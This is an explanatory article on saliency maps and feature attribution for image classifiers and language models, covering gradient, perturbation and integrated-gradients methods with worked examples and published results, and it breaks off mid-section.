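# Saliency Maps for Text and Region-Based Highlighting with LIME and XRAI

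## What a saliency map shows

A saliency map shows how much each part of an input influenced a model's output. Each part gets a score, called its attribution, and researchers also use "attribution" for the act of assigning the scores. The scores usually appear as a heat map over a photograph or as coloured highlighting behind the words of a text. Researchers first made saliency maps for image classifiers. The terms "sensitivity map" and "pixel attribution map" mean much the same thing.

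Two classifiers will serve as examples, one for photographs and one for sentences. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a neural network on 1.2 million labelled photographs. For a new photograph, the network computes a score for each of 1,000 classes and predicts the class with the highest score. In *INTERPRETO*, their paper on a software library they built for explaining language models, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) use a version of the early language model BERT that sorts sentences into six emotions. For "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" it predicts joy, and the highlighting falls mainly on "thrilled".

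Each map concerns one prediction about one input. It shows which parts of the photograph or sentence influenced the prediction, and roughly how much, but not how the model used them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, printed two essentially identical maps for the same photograph of an animal, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for the class "transverse flute". Part of Rudin's complaint is that researchers tend to show only the map for the correct class, so a reader who finds that map sensible cannot know that the map for a wrong class would look just as sensible.

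### The class score and its gradient

A saliency map normally explains a class's logit, the model's raw score for that class before softmax converts it to a probability. Softmax divides the exponential of one class's logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so each probability depends on every class's logit. The probability of "husky" can rise because its logit rose or because the logit for "wolf" fell, and a map of the probability would blend the two effects. Simonyan and colleagues used logits for this reason, and Poché and colleagues made logits the default in their library.

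*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that logits also have a weakness. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves every probability and the training loss unchanged, because the factor exp g(x) cancels in the softmax. But it shifts the gradient of each logit by the gradient of g, which can be anything. Two classifiers that agree on every probability for every input can therefore produce quite different maps. The difference between two logits is unaffected because g cancels.

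A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as each input number changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues came to it by way of the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

S(I) = w·I + b

Here I is the image written as a list of numbers, and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any particular image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the gradient of the class score at that image. To make the map, Simonyan and colleagues run the photograph through the network, then run one backward pass to find the derivative of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue value of every pixel. For each pixel they keep the largest of the three absolute values, so the bright pixels are those where a small change affects the score most.

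Taking absolute values discards the gradient's sign, which often matters little for photographs. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a ball, which produces negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is white on a dark background, though the class is the same. They also recommend capping the values at about the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have gradients so much larger than the rest that the map can otherwise come out almost entirely black.

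The maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues entered theirs in the 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects and got 46.4% error, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had learned only from class labels, not object positions. The map might highlight only the most telling part of an object, so even in this early work on pixel maps they grouped pixels into regions. They took the brightest pixels as seeds and used a colour segmentation algorithm to grow them into a whole region.

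### Grain and edges

Raw gradient maps are speckled with bright pixels in places that mean nothing to a person. Smilkov and colleagues considered several explanations. The scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision. The gradient might also be a poor measure of importance, because a feature can matter a great deal and still have a derivative near zero once the score has levelled off (saturation). They proposed that the derivative fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. To check, they moved in small steps from a photograph towards a copy with noise too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially. To reduce the speckle, they averaged the maps of several dozen noisy copies.

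Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, proved that taking a gradient amplifies rapid fluctuations. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to a model's score changes the score by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10. Fluctuations that barely affect the prediction can therefore dominate the saliency map.

Some of the speckle also comes from the way image networks shrink a picture. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so on the backward pass that position receives the whole gradient and its neighbours get zero. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found a checkerboard pattern in gradients passed back through these layers, and a weaker one when the layers averaged each neighbourhood instead. An untrained network showed a similar trend, which suggests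 that the pattern comes from the architecture rather than from training. After they filtered out the gradient's fine detail, it still predicted small changes in the model's output almost as well as before. Much of the speckle is therefore probably not evidence about the prediction.

The outlines have a different cause, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) worked out for a single-layer toy network in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The network slides a 3-by-3 filter of weights over a greyscale image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Each pixel away from the border is covered by nine positions of the filter, and its gradient is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the result is positive. In a flat patch of sky, all nine positions give the same result, so every pixel inside the patch has the same gradient. Across an edge, some results are positive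 and others are not, so the sum differs. This produces outlines even when the filter's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that a similar principle holds for deep networks.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing routine that uses no model or training data, and for some methods the resemblance was striking. Some maps do depend on the model, though. When the researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, the plain gradient map changed, but the map from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the backward pass, did not. Looking at a map is a poor way to tell whether it depends on the network's weights.

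### The choice of unit

Scoring every pixel of a 224 by 224 image, a common size for classifiers, produces 50,176 scores, more than anyone would read. Segmentation reduces that number by dividing the input into larger units. For images, the usual unit is the superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) build heat maps to accompany a detector of AI-generated photographs. For the map intended for users, they divide a square of 336 by 336 pixels into 48 superpixels, so each score covers about 2,350 pixels on average.

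A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and represents each token by an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. A gradient map of text starts with a derivative for each of those numbers and combines them into one score per token. Scoring whole sentences produces fewer scores, since a long film review may have hundreds of tokens but only ten sentences. The library of Poché and colleagues can score tokens, words or sentences, and it scores words by default because fragments of words are hard to interpret.

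Fewer units make a map easier to read, since people can hold about seven things in mind at once, give or take two, according to an old estimate that Rudin cites. But combining words into larger units can hide opposing effects. Suppose that in the sentence "The acting is superb but the plot is dreadful", "superb" adds 3 to the score for a favourable review and "dreadful" subtracts 3. A map of words highlights both strongly in opposite colours, while a map that sums within sentences leaves this one blank, as though none of its words had affected the score.

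### Gradients from inside, changes from outside

One way to score a unit of any kind is to take gradients from inside the model, which requires access to the model's weights. The other is to change the input and measure how the output changes. A copy of the input with some parts masked, removed or altered is called a perturbation. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced the simplest perturbation method, occlusion, for image networks. Occlusion covers one patch of the image, records how far the class score falls, then moves the patch and repeats. For the emotion classifier, the equivalent is to mask "thrilled" and measure how much the logit for joy drops.

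A method that covers part of an input has to put something in its place. Many methods of both families compare the input with a baseline, a reference input meant to carry no information, such as a black image or a row of mask tokens. The choice of baseline can determine the attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two numbers, with the input (1, 1) and the output 1. With the baseline (0, 0), changing either number alone leaves the output at 0, and the methods applied in the paper give each number half the credit. With the baseline (1, 0), only the second number differs from the input, so it gets all the credit. Both results satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. They differ because each explains the change from a different baseline.

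Gradient and perturbation methods are closely related, since a gradient measures how quickly the score changes under a very small perturbation. They can give different results when the perturbation is large. For example, if a score rises as a feature strengthens and then levels off, the gradient on the level part is zero, even though removing the feature lowers the score. However, removing a feature may produce an input unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a grey square in it.

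Perturbation is also slower than using gradients. Kuturin and colleagues found that integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline, took about 1 second per map. Blurring one superpixel at a time took 5 seconds, and occlusion took 45 seconds. Muzellec and colleagues found that perturbation methods scored higher than gradient methods on faithfulness, but they measured faithfulness by removing and restoring pixels, which may favour methods that work the same way.

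LIME is a perturbation method that hides random sets of words or superpixels and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. XRAI starts from gradient-based pixel scores and pools them into regions. Grad-CAM, a common point of comparison, uses gradients only at a late layer of the network, where the image is represented as a coarse grid.

### Looking right and being right

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually used, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation for it. They add that human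 approval cannot establish faithfulness, because people who could judge it would already understand the model and not need an explanation. Since no one can observe a model's reasoning directly, researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out.

Kuturin and colleagues give a clear example of a highlight that looks right but is wrong. They took 200 photographs in which an AI tool had edited a known region and measured how well various maps overlapped with that region. They then blurred the area each map highlighted and compared the change in the detector's score with the change from blurring at random. One of the maps was a plain blob in the centre of the picture, drawn without using the detector.

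| Map | Overlap with the edit | Effect of deletion, beyond random (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.170 | 0 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.462 | +0.037 (−0.055 to +0.098) |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | +0.176 (+0.139 to +0.220) |
| One superpixel blurred at a time | 0.424 | +0.135 (+0.105 to +0.170) |

The blob ranked second of all 18 maps on overlap, just behind the best at 0.466, because edited objects are usually near the middle of a photograph. But blurring the centre had no demonstrable advantage over blurring at random, and it did worse than random on 60 fully generated images. Occlusion overlapped far less with the edit but easily passed the deletion test.

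A highlight that looks wrong can also be accurate. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier trained on images with a small marker in one corner. The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but would not in real use. On clean images, where that corner was empty, the brightest point of the map still fell there 92% of the time for Grad-CAM and 56% of the time for the plain gradient. A person would dismiss a highlight on an empty corner, even though this classifier's fault is that it relies on that corner.

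The last row of the table shows the effect of using larger units. Blurring superpixels is a form of occlusion in which the patches follow the shapes in the picture. Switching to superpixels raised the overlap with the edited object from 0.256 to 0.424 and cut the time by a factor of eight. The effect of deletion fell somewhat, though the intervals overlap, and on the wholly generated images the superpixel map no longer clearly beat random. Regions that follow the outlines of objects tend to look sensible whatever scores they receive, because a segmentation algorithm drew the outlines, not the model. Any coarser highlight, in a picture or a text, may therefore owe some of its clarity to how the units were drawn, and merging the finer scores may hide differences between them.

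## Gradient saliency for words

A highlighted word's score combines separate scores, one for each number in the token's embedding. Researchers use several rules to combine them, and the choice of rule can change which word scores highest.

### From pixels to embeddings

A gradient measures the effect of a slight change in the input. A pixel's brightness can change slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51, but a word can only be replaced by another word, such as "good" by "fine". The network, however, converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. The backward pass can differentiate every step after the lookup, so the class score has a gradient with respect to each token's embedding. That gradient contains one derivative for each number in the embedding, or 768 in the standard version of BERT.

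In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues to text. They trained three small recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Each word had an embedding of 60 numbers, and they drew the absolute value of the derivative for each number as a coloured cell in that word's row. For "I hate the movie", the row for "hate" stood out in all three networks.

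The map for a longer sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", was more puzzling. The simplest network had high derivatives only in the second clause, yet it correctly classified the sentence as very negative. Given only "though the plot is interesting", the network confidently predicted a positive label, so the first clause must have determined the negative prediction despite its low derivatives. Li and colleagues treated this as a limitation of the method, since a first derivative only roughly approximates a highly nonlinear function.

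### One score per word

The simplest rules measure the size of the gradient vector. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of its entries, and the L2 norm is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. According to Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Li and colleagues used the L1 norm or the mean absolute value, which rank words identically, and later researchers used the L2 norm. Others averaged the derivatives without taking absolute values.

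Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, derived a different rule. They wrote each word as a list with one entry for every item in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word itself and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the embedding table by this list picks out the word's embedding. Unlike the word itself, the entries can change slightly, so the score has a derivative with respect to the entry that equals 1. This derivative is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, computed by multiplying each derivative in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adding the results. The rule is now called gradient times input. If every number in the embedding grows by 1%, the score changes by about 0.01 times the dot product.

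Suppose a classifier reads "not good film", its embeddings have only two numbers each, and the score is the logit for a favourable review.

| Word | Gradient | Embedding | L1 norm | L2 norm | Mean | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | (−2, 1) | (0.5, 0.2) | 3 | 2.24 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| good | (1, 1) | (1.2, 0.6) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.8 |
| film | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.4, 0.4) | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

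Both norms rank "not" highest, while the dot product ranks "good" highest. The L2 norm is the rate at which the logit would rise if the embedding moved in the direction of steepest increase, which may not lead to any real word. The dot product measures change only along the direction from the zero vector to the word's own embedding. "Good" has a large dot product because its embedding is long and points roughly the same way as its gradient. "Film" has a dot product of 0 because its gradient and embedding are at right angles, although moving its embedding in another direction would change the logit.

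Norms have no sign, so a map of norms would show "not" and "good" in the same colour. The dot product is signed. The −0.8 for "not" means that scaling up the word's embedding lowers the logit for a favourable review, and the 1.8 for "good" means that scaling up its embedding raises the logit. We could conclude that deleting "not" raises the logit by 0.8 only if the logit were linear in the embedding all the way down to the zero vector and the zero vector represented an absent word.

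The plain mean also has a sign, but the sign is hard to interpret. It shows whether the network's output rises or falls when every number in the embedding increases by the same small amount. Such an increase has no clear meaning for a word, unlike raising a pixel's red, green and blue values together, which makes the pixel brighter. Suppose the first layer after the embeddings is linear, and someone reverses the sign of the first number in every embedding and of the weights that multiply it. The network's predictions, the norms and the dot products all stay the same, but the mean for "not" changes from −0.5 to 1.5.

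The plain mean has performed poorly in experiments, but neither norms nor dot products have consistently beaten the other. Bastings and colleagues planted a special token in film reviews so that it determined the label, and checked how often each rule gave that token the highest score. On short reviews classified by BERT, the L2 norm succeeded 99% of the time, the mean 41% and the dot product 29%. On an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, the dot product succeeded every time, the L2 norm 95% of the time and the mean 28%. When a pair of tokens determined the label, the L2 norm still did well on BERT but found only about half of the pair on the LSTM, so a rule that works well on one architecture may fail on another.

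Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, found a similar gap with a broader set of measures, including agreement with people's highlights and the effect of masking words. They multiplied each derivative by the matching embedding number, then either averaged the products or took their L2 norm. For BERT on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, averaging scored 0.364 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, and the L2 norm scored 0.796. For the measures that depend on ranking, a likelier cause than the one they suggest is that positive and negative products cancel within a word, as "superb" and "dreadful" do when merged in a sentence's score. They suggest that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words, but the average is the dot product divided by a constant, which cannot change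 the ranking of the words.

Dot products have an advantage for larger units because they can be added together. If a tokenizer splits a word into two pieces, the sum of their dot products is the rate at which the score changes when both embeddings are scaled up together. A sum of norms has no comparable meaning. Denil and colleagues scored whole sentences, using a network that computes an embedding for each sentence of a film review and then classifies the review from those embeddings. They applied the dot product to the sentence embeddings, ignored its sign, and passed the top-scoring fifth of the sentences to a separate, simpler classifier. Its accuracy was 82.8%, against 83.0% on full reviews and 73.2% on the same proportion of randomly chosen sentences. One score per sentence was evidently enough to find sentences that carry a review's opinion, but the result doesn't show whether the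 first network relied on those sentences, because accuracy was measured on a different classifier.

### Adding up gradients along a path

All of these rules use the gradient at a single point, so all of them can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has only one input:

F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

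F rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, even though x is the only input and F would be 0 if x were 0.

Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. A point on this line is x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. As α increases, input number i moves at the constant rate x_i − x′_i, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

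Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i

Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in the output, F(x) − F(x′). The attribution of input number i is its own term in that sum:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the point on the line is 2α. The slope of F is 1 when α is below 0.5 and 0 above it, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 between baseline and input gives an attribution of 1, which equals F(2) − F(0).

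Completeness follows from the derivation, because the attributions are the terms of a sum that equals F(x) − F(x′). A program approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. In the example, five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0) give an attribution of 0.8, because only two of them lie on the slope, while 25 points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend using completeness to check the approximation, by comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output and adding points if the two differ.

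For text, integrated gradients gives an attribution for every number in every embedding. Summing these within a token gives it a signed score and preserves completeness. Completeness also holds for words and sentences, because their scores add up to the same total as the token scores. Taking a norm within each token instead loses both the sign and completeness.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. A method from economics gives each input half the credit by switching the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the results. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat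 subjective". They also offered a proof that integrated gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties, but other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of conditions that do single it out within a class of methods.

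Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. "How many" received high attributions for a numerical answer, as expected. So did "total number", which suggested a new rule for a hand-written system. In a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, "charles" received a high attribution for a yes-or-no answer. A person's name should be irrelevant to the answer type, so the map had probably revealed a fault in the network.

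### What counts as no word

Text has no baseline as obvious as the black image is for photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding to the zero vector. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings of small magnitude, so a zero vector represents the least important word possible, though they acknowledge that a sequence of zero vectors is not a valid input. Other options are the embeddings of special tokens, such as the padding token, which fills out short texts to a common length, and the unknown token, which replaces words outside the vocabulary. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) recommends the mask token where a model has one, because the model learned during pre-training to treat it as a placeholder for missing text.

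The choice greatly affects which word ranks first, as Bastings and colleagues found with their planted tokens. The table shows the share of texts in which integrated gradients ranked the planted token first for BERT.

| Baseline and output | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector, logit | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Padding token, logit | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
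| Mask token, logit | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Mask token, probability | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

The mask token was the safest baseline overall, but the L2 norm of a single gradient reached 0.99 on all three datasets. The LSTM was much less sensitive to the baseline. The zero vector, the padding token and the unknown token all succeeded at least 99% of the time with logits.

For BERT, the zero-vector results matched those for gradient times input in every experiment, so averaging 100 or even 1,000 gradients brought no improvement. A likely reason is layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard spread before the rest of the network uses it. Halving a vector before this step leaves the step's output unchanged. The score may therefore stay flat until very near the zero vector and then change abruptly, where evenly spaced points miss the change. If so, the attributions would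 sum to well short of F(x) − F(x′), which the completeness check would reveal.

### Paths through real words

Even with a sensible baseline, the points along the path may not be sensible inputs. For example, the vector halfway between the embeddings of "good" and the padding token belongs to no word. Sanyal and Ren (2021) argue in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* that a model trained only on real embeddings may have meaningless gradients at such points. They instead bend the path so that it passes close to real words, building it backwards from the word to the baseline by repeating two steps.

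The program picks one of the current word's nearest neighbours in the embedding table as an anchor. It then adjusts the anchor so that each number in its embedding lies between the word's value and the baseline's. Suppose "good" is (1.2, 0.6), the baseline is (0, 0), the path has ten steps and the anchor is "fine", with the made-up embedding (0.9, 0.8). The 0.9 lies between 0 and 1.2, so it stays. The 0.8 is above 0.6, so the program replaces it with the word's value moved a tenth of the way to the baseline, which is 0.54. The next point is (0.9, 0.54), and the search continues among the neighbours of "fine".

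After completing the path, the program multiplies the gradient at each point by the distance to the next point and adds up the results. These distances are uneven and can be large, so using more realistic points makes the approximation to the integral rougher. The Greedy variant picks the anchor that needs the smallest adjustment, while the MaxCount variant picks the anchor with the most numbers already in range.

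Sanyal and Ren tested both variants on three models, each trained on three sets of film reviews, and report improvements in eight of the nine cases. One of their measures was comprehensiveness, which is how much the predicted class's probability drops when the top-scoring 20% of words are removed. A larger drop is better. The table compares ordinary integrated gradients with the Greedy variant. The percentages show how much closer the points came to real words on average.

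| Model | SST2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.248 → 0.310 (33% closer) | 0.182 → 0.319 (32%) | 0.208 → 0.257 (5%) |
| BERT | 0.237 → 0.292 (18%) | 0.107 → 0.221 (14%) | 0.203 → 0.267 (18%) |
| RoBERTa | 0.222 → 0.218 (31%) | 0.226 → 0.198 (32%) | 0.149 → 0.148 (31%) |

The gains for DistilBERT and BERT are substantial, but distance to real words does not explain the pattern very well. RoBERTa's points moved about a third of the way towards real words, yet its comprehensiveness did not improve. DistilBERT improved clearly on Rotten Tomatoes, although its points hardly came any closer. Something else must account for at least part of the difference.

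*Sequential Integrated Gradients* also objects to the discretized path because changing every word at once, even to nearby real words, can change the sentence's meaning. It proposes changing one word at a time. To score "good" in "the movie was good", the program replaces only "good" with the mask token and moves its embedding in a straight line back to the original, while "the movie was" stays fixed. It integrates the gradient with respect to that embedding, then starts again with the next word. Most of the sentence is therefore real at every point, though the moving embedding still passes through vectors that belong to no word.

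Since only one word changes along each path, by completeness the attributions within that word's embedding sum to the logit for the full sentence minus the logit with that word masked, which is the occlusion score. If only a signed total per word is needed, masking the word and running the model once more gives the same answer with far less computation.

The word-by-word approach also brings back a form of saturation. For example, a review might call a film both "superb" and "brilliant", where either word alone is enough to bring the output to 1. We can model this as F(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1). Removing one word leaves the output at 1, so each word gets an attribution of 0. Ordinary integrated gradients moves both words together from (0, 0) and gives each of them 0.5. Keeping the rest of the sentence intact makes the inputs more natural, but it can understate the importance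 of words that have the same effect.

### Logits or probabilities

Sundararajan and colleagues defined integrated gradients for a network whose output lies between 0 and 1, such as a probability, while later researchers often use logits. For a classifier with two classes, the probability p is a function of a single logit f, and the two gradients are related by

∇p = p(1 − p) × ∇f

Switching from logits to probabilities multiplies every word's score by the same factor, p(1 − p), so the ranking doesn't change. Bastings and colleagues report the same results for logits and probabilities when they use norms or dot products.

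With integrated gradients, the factor varies along the path. It is largest where p is near 0.5 and close to zero where the classifier is confident, so gradients from the part of the path where the classifier is uncertain dominate the total. This is probably why switching from the logit to the probability cut the success rate on Wikipedia comments from 0.69 to 0.27 (last two rows of the table of baselines). With more than two classes, even a single gradient can rank words differently for the probability than for the logit, because the gradient of one class's probability also includes the gradients of all the other logits.

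### Current software and a comparison on translation

Interpreto, a library by Poché and colleagues, offers six gradient methods for language models. They are the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, two SmoothGrad variants that use squares or variances, and GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the input and random baselines. The library also offers four perturbation methods, including LIME and occlusion, but it has neither discretized nor sequential integrated gradients. By default it multiplies gradients by the input, which Poché and colleagues justify on formal grounds. Bastings and colleagues' results for BERT are a reason to compare that default with a norm before relying on it.

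Inseq, another library, specializes in models that generate text. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) used it in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* to compare eight methods on translation into English. They reasoned that a good map of how a trained model translates should help another model learn to do the same. Using a trained translation model as the teacher, they scored each token of the source sentence for every word of the translation. For the gradient methods they used the L2 norm within each token, because it did better than averaging whenever they tried both. They then trained a student model from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs per language, giving it the teacher's maps along with the sentences in both training and the final test.

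Nourbakhsh and colleagues fed the maps into the student's attention mechanism, which determines how much each token draws on the others. They tried adding the map to the attention scores, averaging the two, replacing the scores with the map, and multiplying the two. Multiplying generally worked best. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The teacher is Marian-MT, a model with about 74 million parameters.

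| Map given to the student | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 |
| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 |
| Plain gradient | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Gradient times activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| Attention weights | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
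| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |

DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network instead of gradients. Value zeroing blanks out what one token contributes to the attention mechanism and measures how much the other tokens' vectors change. Random maps lowered the scores to 23.0 for German, 24.9 for French and 38.0 for Arabic, so the gains depend on what the maps contain.

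Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps from the correct translation, so a student given a map at test time also gets hints about the answer. These gains therefore do not mean that the students became better translators, and the researchers use the scores only to compare methods. To get closer to measuring faithfulness, they repeated the experiment with the teacher's own translations as the target. The German score rose from 54.6 without a map to 66.6 with the plain gradient, 67.3 with integrated gradients and 75.4 with attention weights. The methods ranked in much the same order as before.

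Attention weights and value zeroing may also have had a built-in advantage, since the maps went into the student's attention mechanism. In a further experiment that supports this suspicion, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a separate network of the same general type to predict the maps, and measured how often it found the three highest-scoring source tokens for each word of the translation. Its success correlated with the students' BLEU scores at between 0.88 and 0.97. The comparison therefore favours maps that this type of network can easily reproduce, which are not necessarily the most faithful.

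The comparison among the gradient methods is fairer. Integrated gradients beat the plain gradient by 1.6 points for German and 2.2 for French and tied with it for Arabic, but they require computing many gradients per map instead of one. The best gradient method for all three languages took the gradient at the last layer of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the source sentence. It was also the best when the teacher was mBART, a deeper model with 610 million parameters. With mBART and German, the plain gradient and integrated gradients added less than 3 points even with multiplication, and averaging them with the attention scores made the student worse than having no map. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that gradients become less sharp as they pass back through a deep network. Stopping at a later layer means passing back through fewer layers, but the vector at each position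 there also contains information from the surrounding words, so a highlight on one word may partly belong to its neighbours.

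## Highlighting the prompt of a model that generates text

A classifier makes one prediction per text, but a language model predicts each token of its answer separately, choosing among tens of thousands of candidates based on the prompt and the answer so far. A full set of attributions is therefore a table with a row for each input token and a column for each output token. A 500-token prompt and a 100-token answer produce 50,000 scores, not counting the influence of earlier answer tokens on later ones.

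The library of Poché and colleagues lets the reader select one output token and see the highlighting for that token alone. In their example, the small model Qwen3-0.6B processes the words "for HF language models", and the reader selects "models". The most influential token is "language", the word just before it. This is probably accurate, but the reader learns very little from it.

### One token instead of another

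Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found that gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the token immediately before the prediction. For example, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". "From" matters because it rules out words such as "bark" that would be ungrammatical after it. But "crying" and "walking" would be just as grammatical, and the map does not show why GPT-2 predicted "barking" instead.

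Their solution is to explain the difference between two logits, one for the token the model predicted (the target) and one for an alternative that the reader names (the foil). The gradient for input token i becomes

g*(x_i) = ∇(logit of target − logit of foil)

where the derivative is with respect to that token's embedding x_i. The usual rules then turn this gradient into a score, either by taking its norm or by multiplying it with the embedding. The same idea works for perturbations. Suppose that erasing "from" lowers the logits of "barking" and "crying" by 4 each, while erasing "dog" lowers "barking" by 2 and raises "crying" by 0.5. The contrastive score is 0 for "from" and 2.5 for "dog". In the real example, "dog" stands out when the foil is "crying", and "stop" stands out when the foil is "walking".

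The difference between two logits also avoids the weakness of single logits described earlier. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the corresponding probabilities, so two models with the same probabilities for every input have the same contrastive gradients.

Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ by one word, only one of which is grammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". A rule marked the word that determines the correct form, here "teenagers". Across 12 types of pair and two models, contrastive maps generally ranked the marked word higher than ordinary maps did, and ordinary maps did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the marked word and the prediction. These results are evidence of faithfulness only if the models rely on the same words as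 a grammarian would.

They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two tokens GPT-2 had favoured. Across 4,000 answers, accuracy was 61.4% without a map, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. It was 63.1% with erasure and 64.6% with contrastive erasure. The contrastive gains were statistically significant but small. GPT-2 had favoured the wrong word in half of the examples, and on those the students scored 48.3% without a map and 52.3% with either contrastive map, which is close to guessing. The maps therefore helped little with the model's mistakes, which are often why people want an explanation.

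A contrastive map also depends on the choice of foil. Yin and Neubig computed maps for 10,000 foils per target and grouped the foils with similar maps. For example, with the target "he", the foils "she", "her", "herself" and "hers" fell into one group, so one of them could probably stand in for the others.

### The whole distribution

Sometimes there is no obvious foil. A translation model may have a dozen acceptable ways to continue a sentence, and a reader may want to know which source words shaped the prediction as a whole. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of gradient methods that covers this case.

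The methods start from the hidden state y, the list of numbers that the model's final layer computes at the last position of the text. The logits are z = Wy, where the matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The Jacobian J_t contains the rate at which each number in y changes with each number in the embedding of input token t. A model that uses 2,000 numbers per token would need 2,000 backward passes to compute it. Liu and colleagues instead choose a direction v in the space of hidden states and define

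Influence of token t = ‖vᵀJ_t‖

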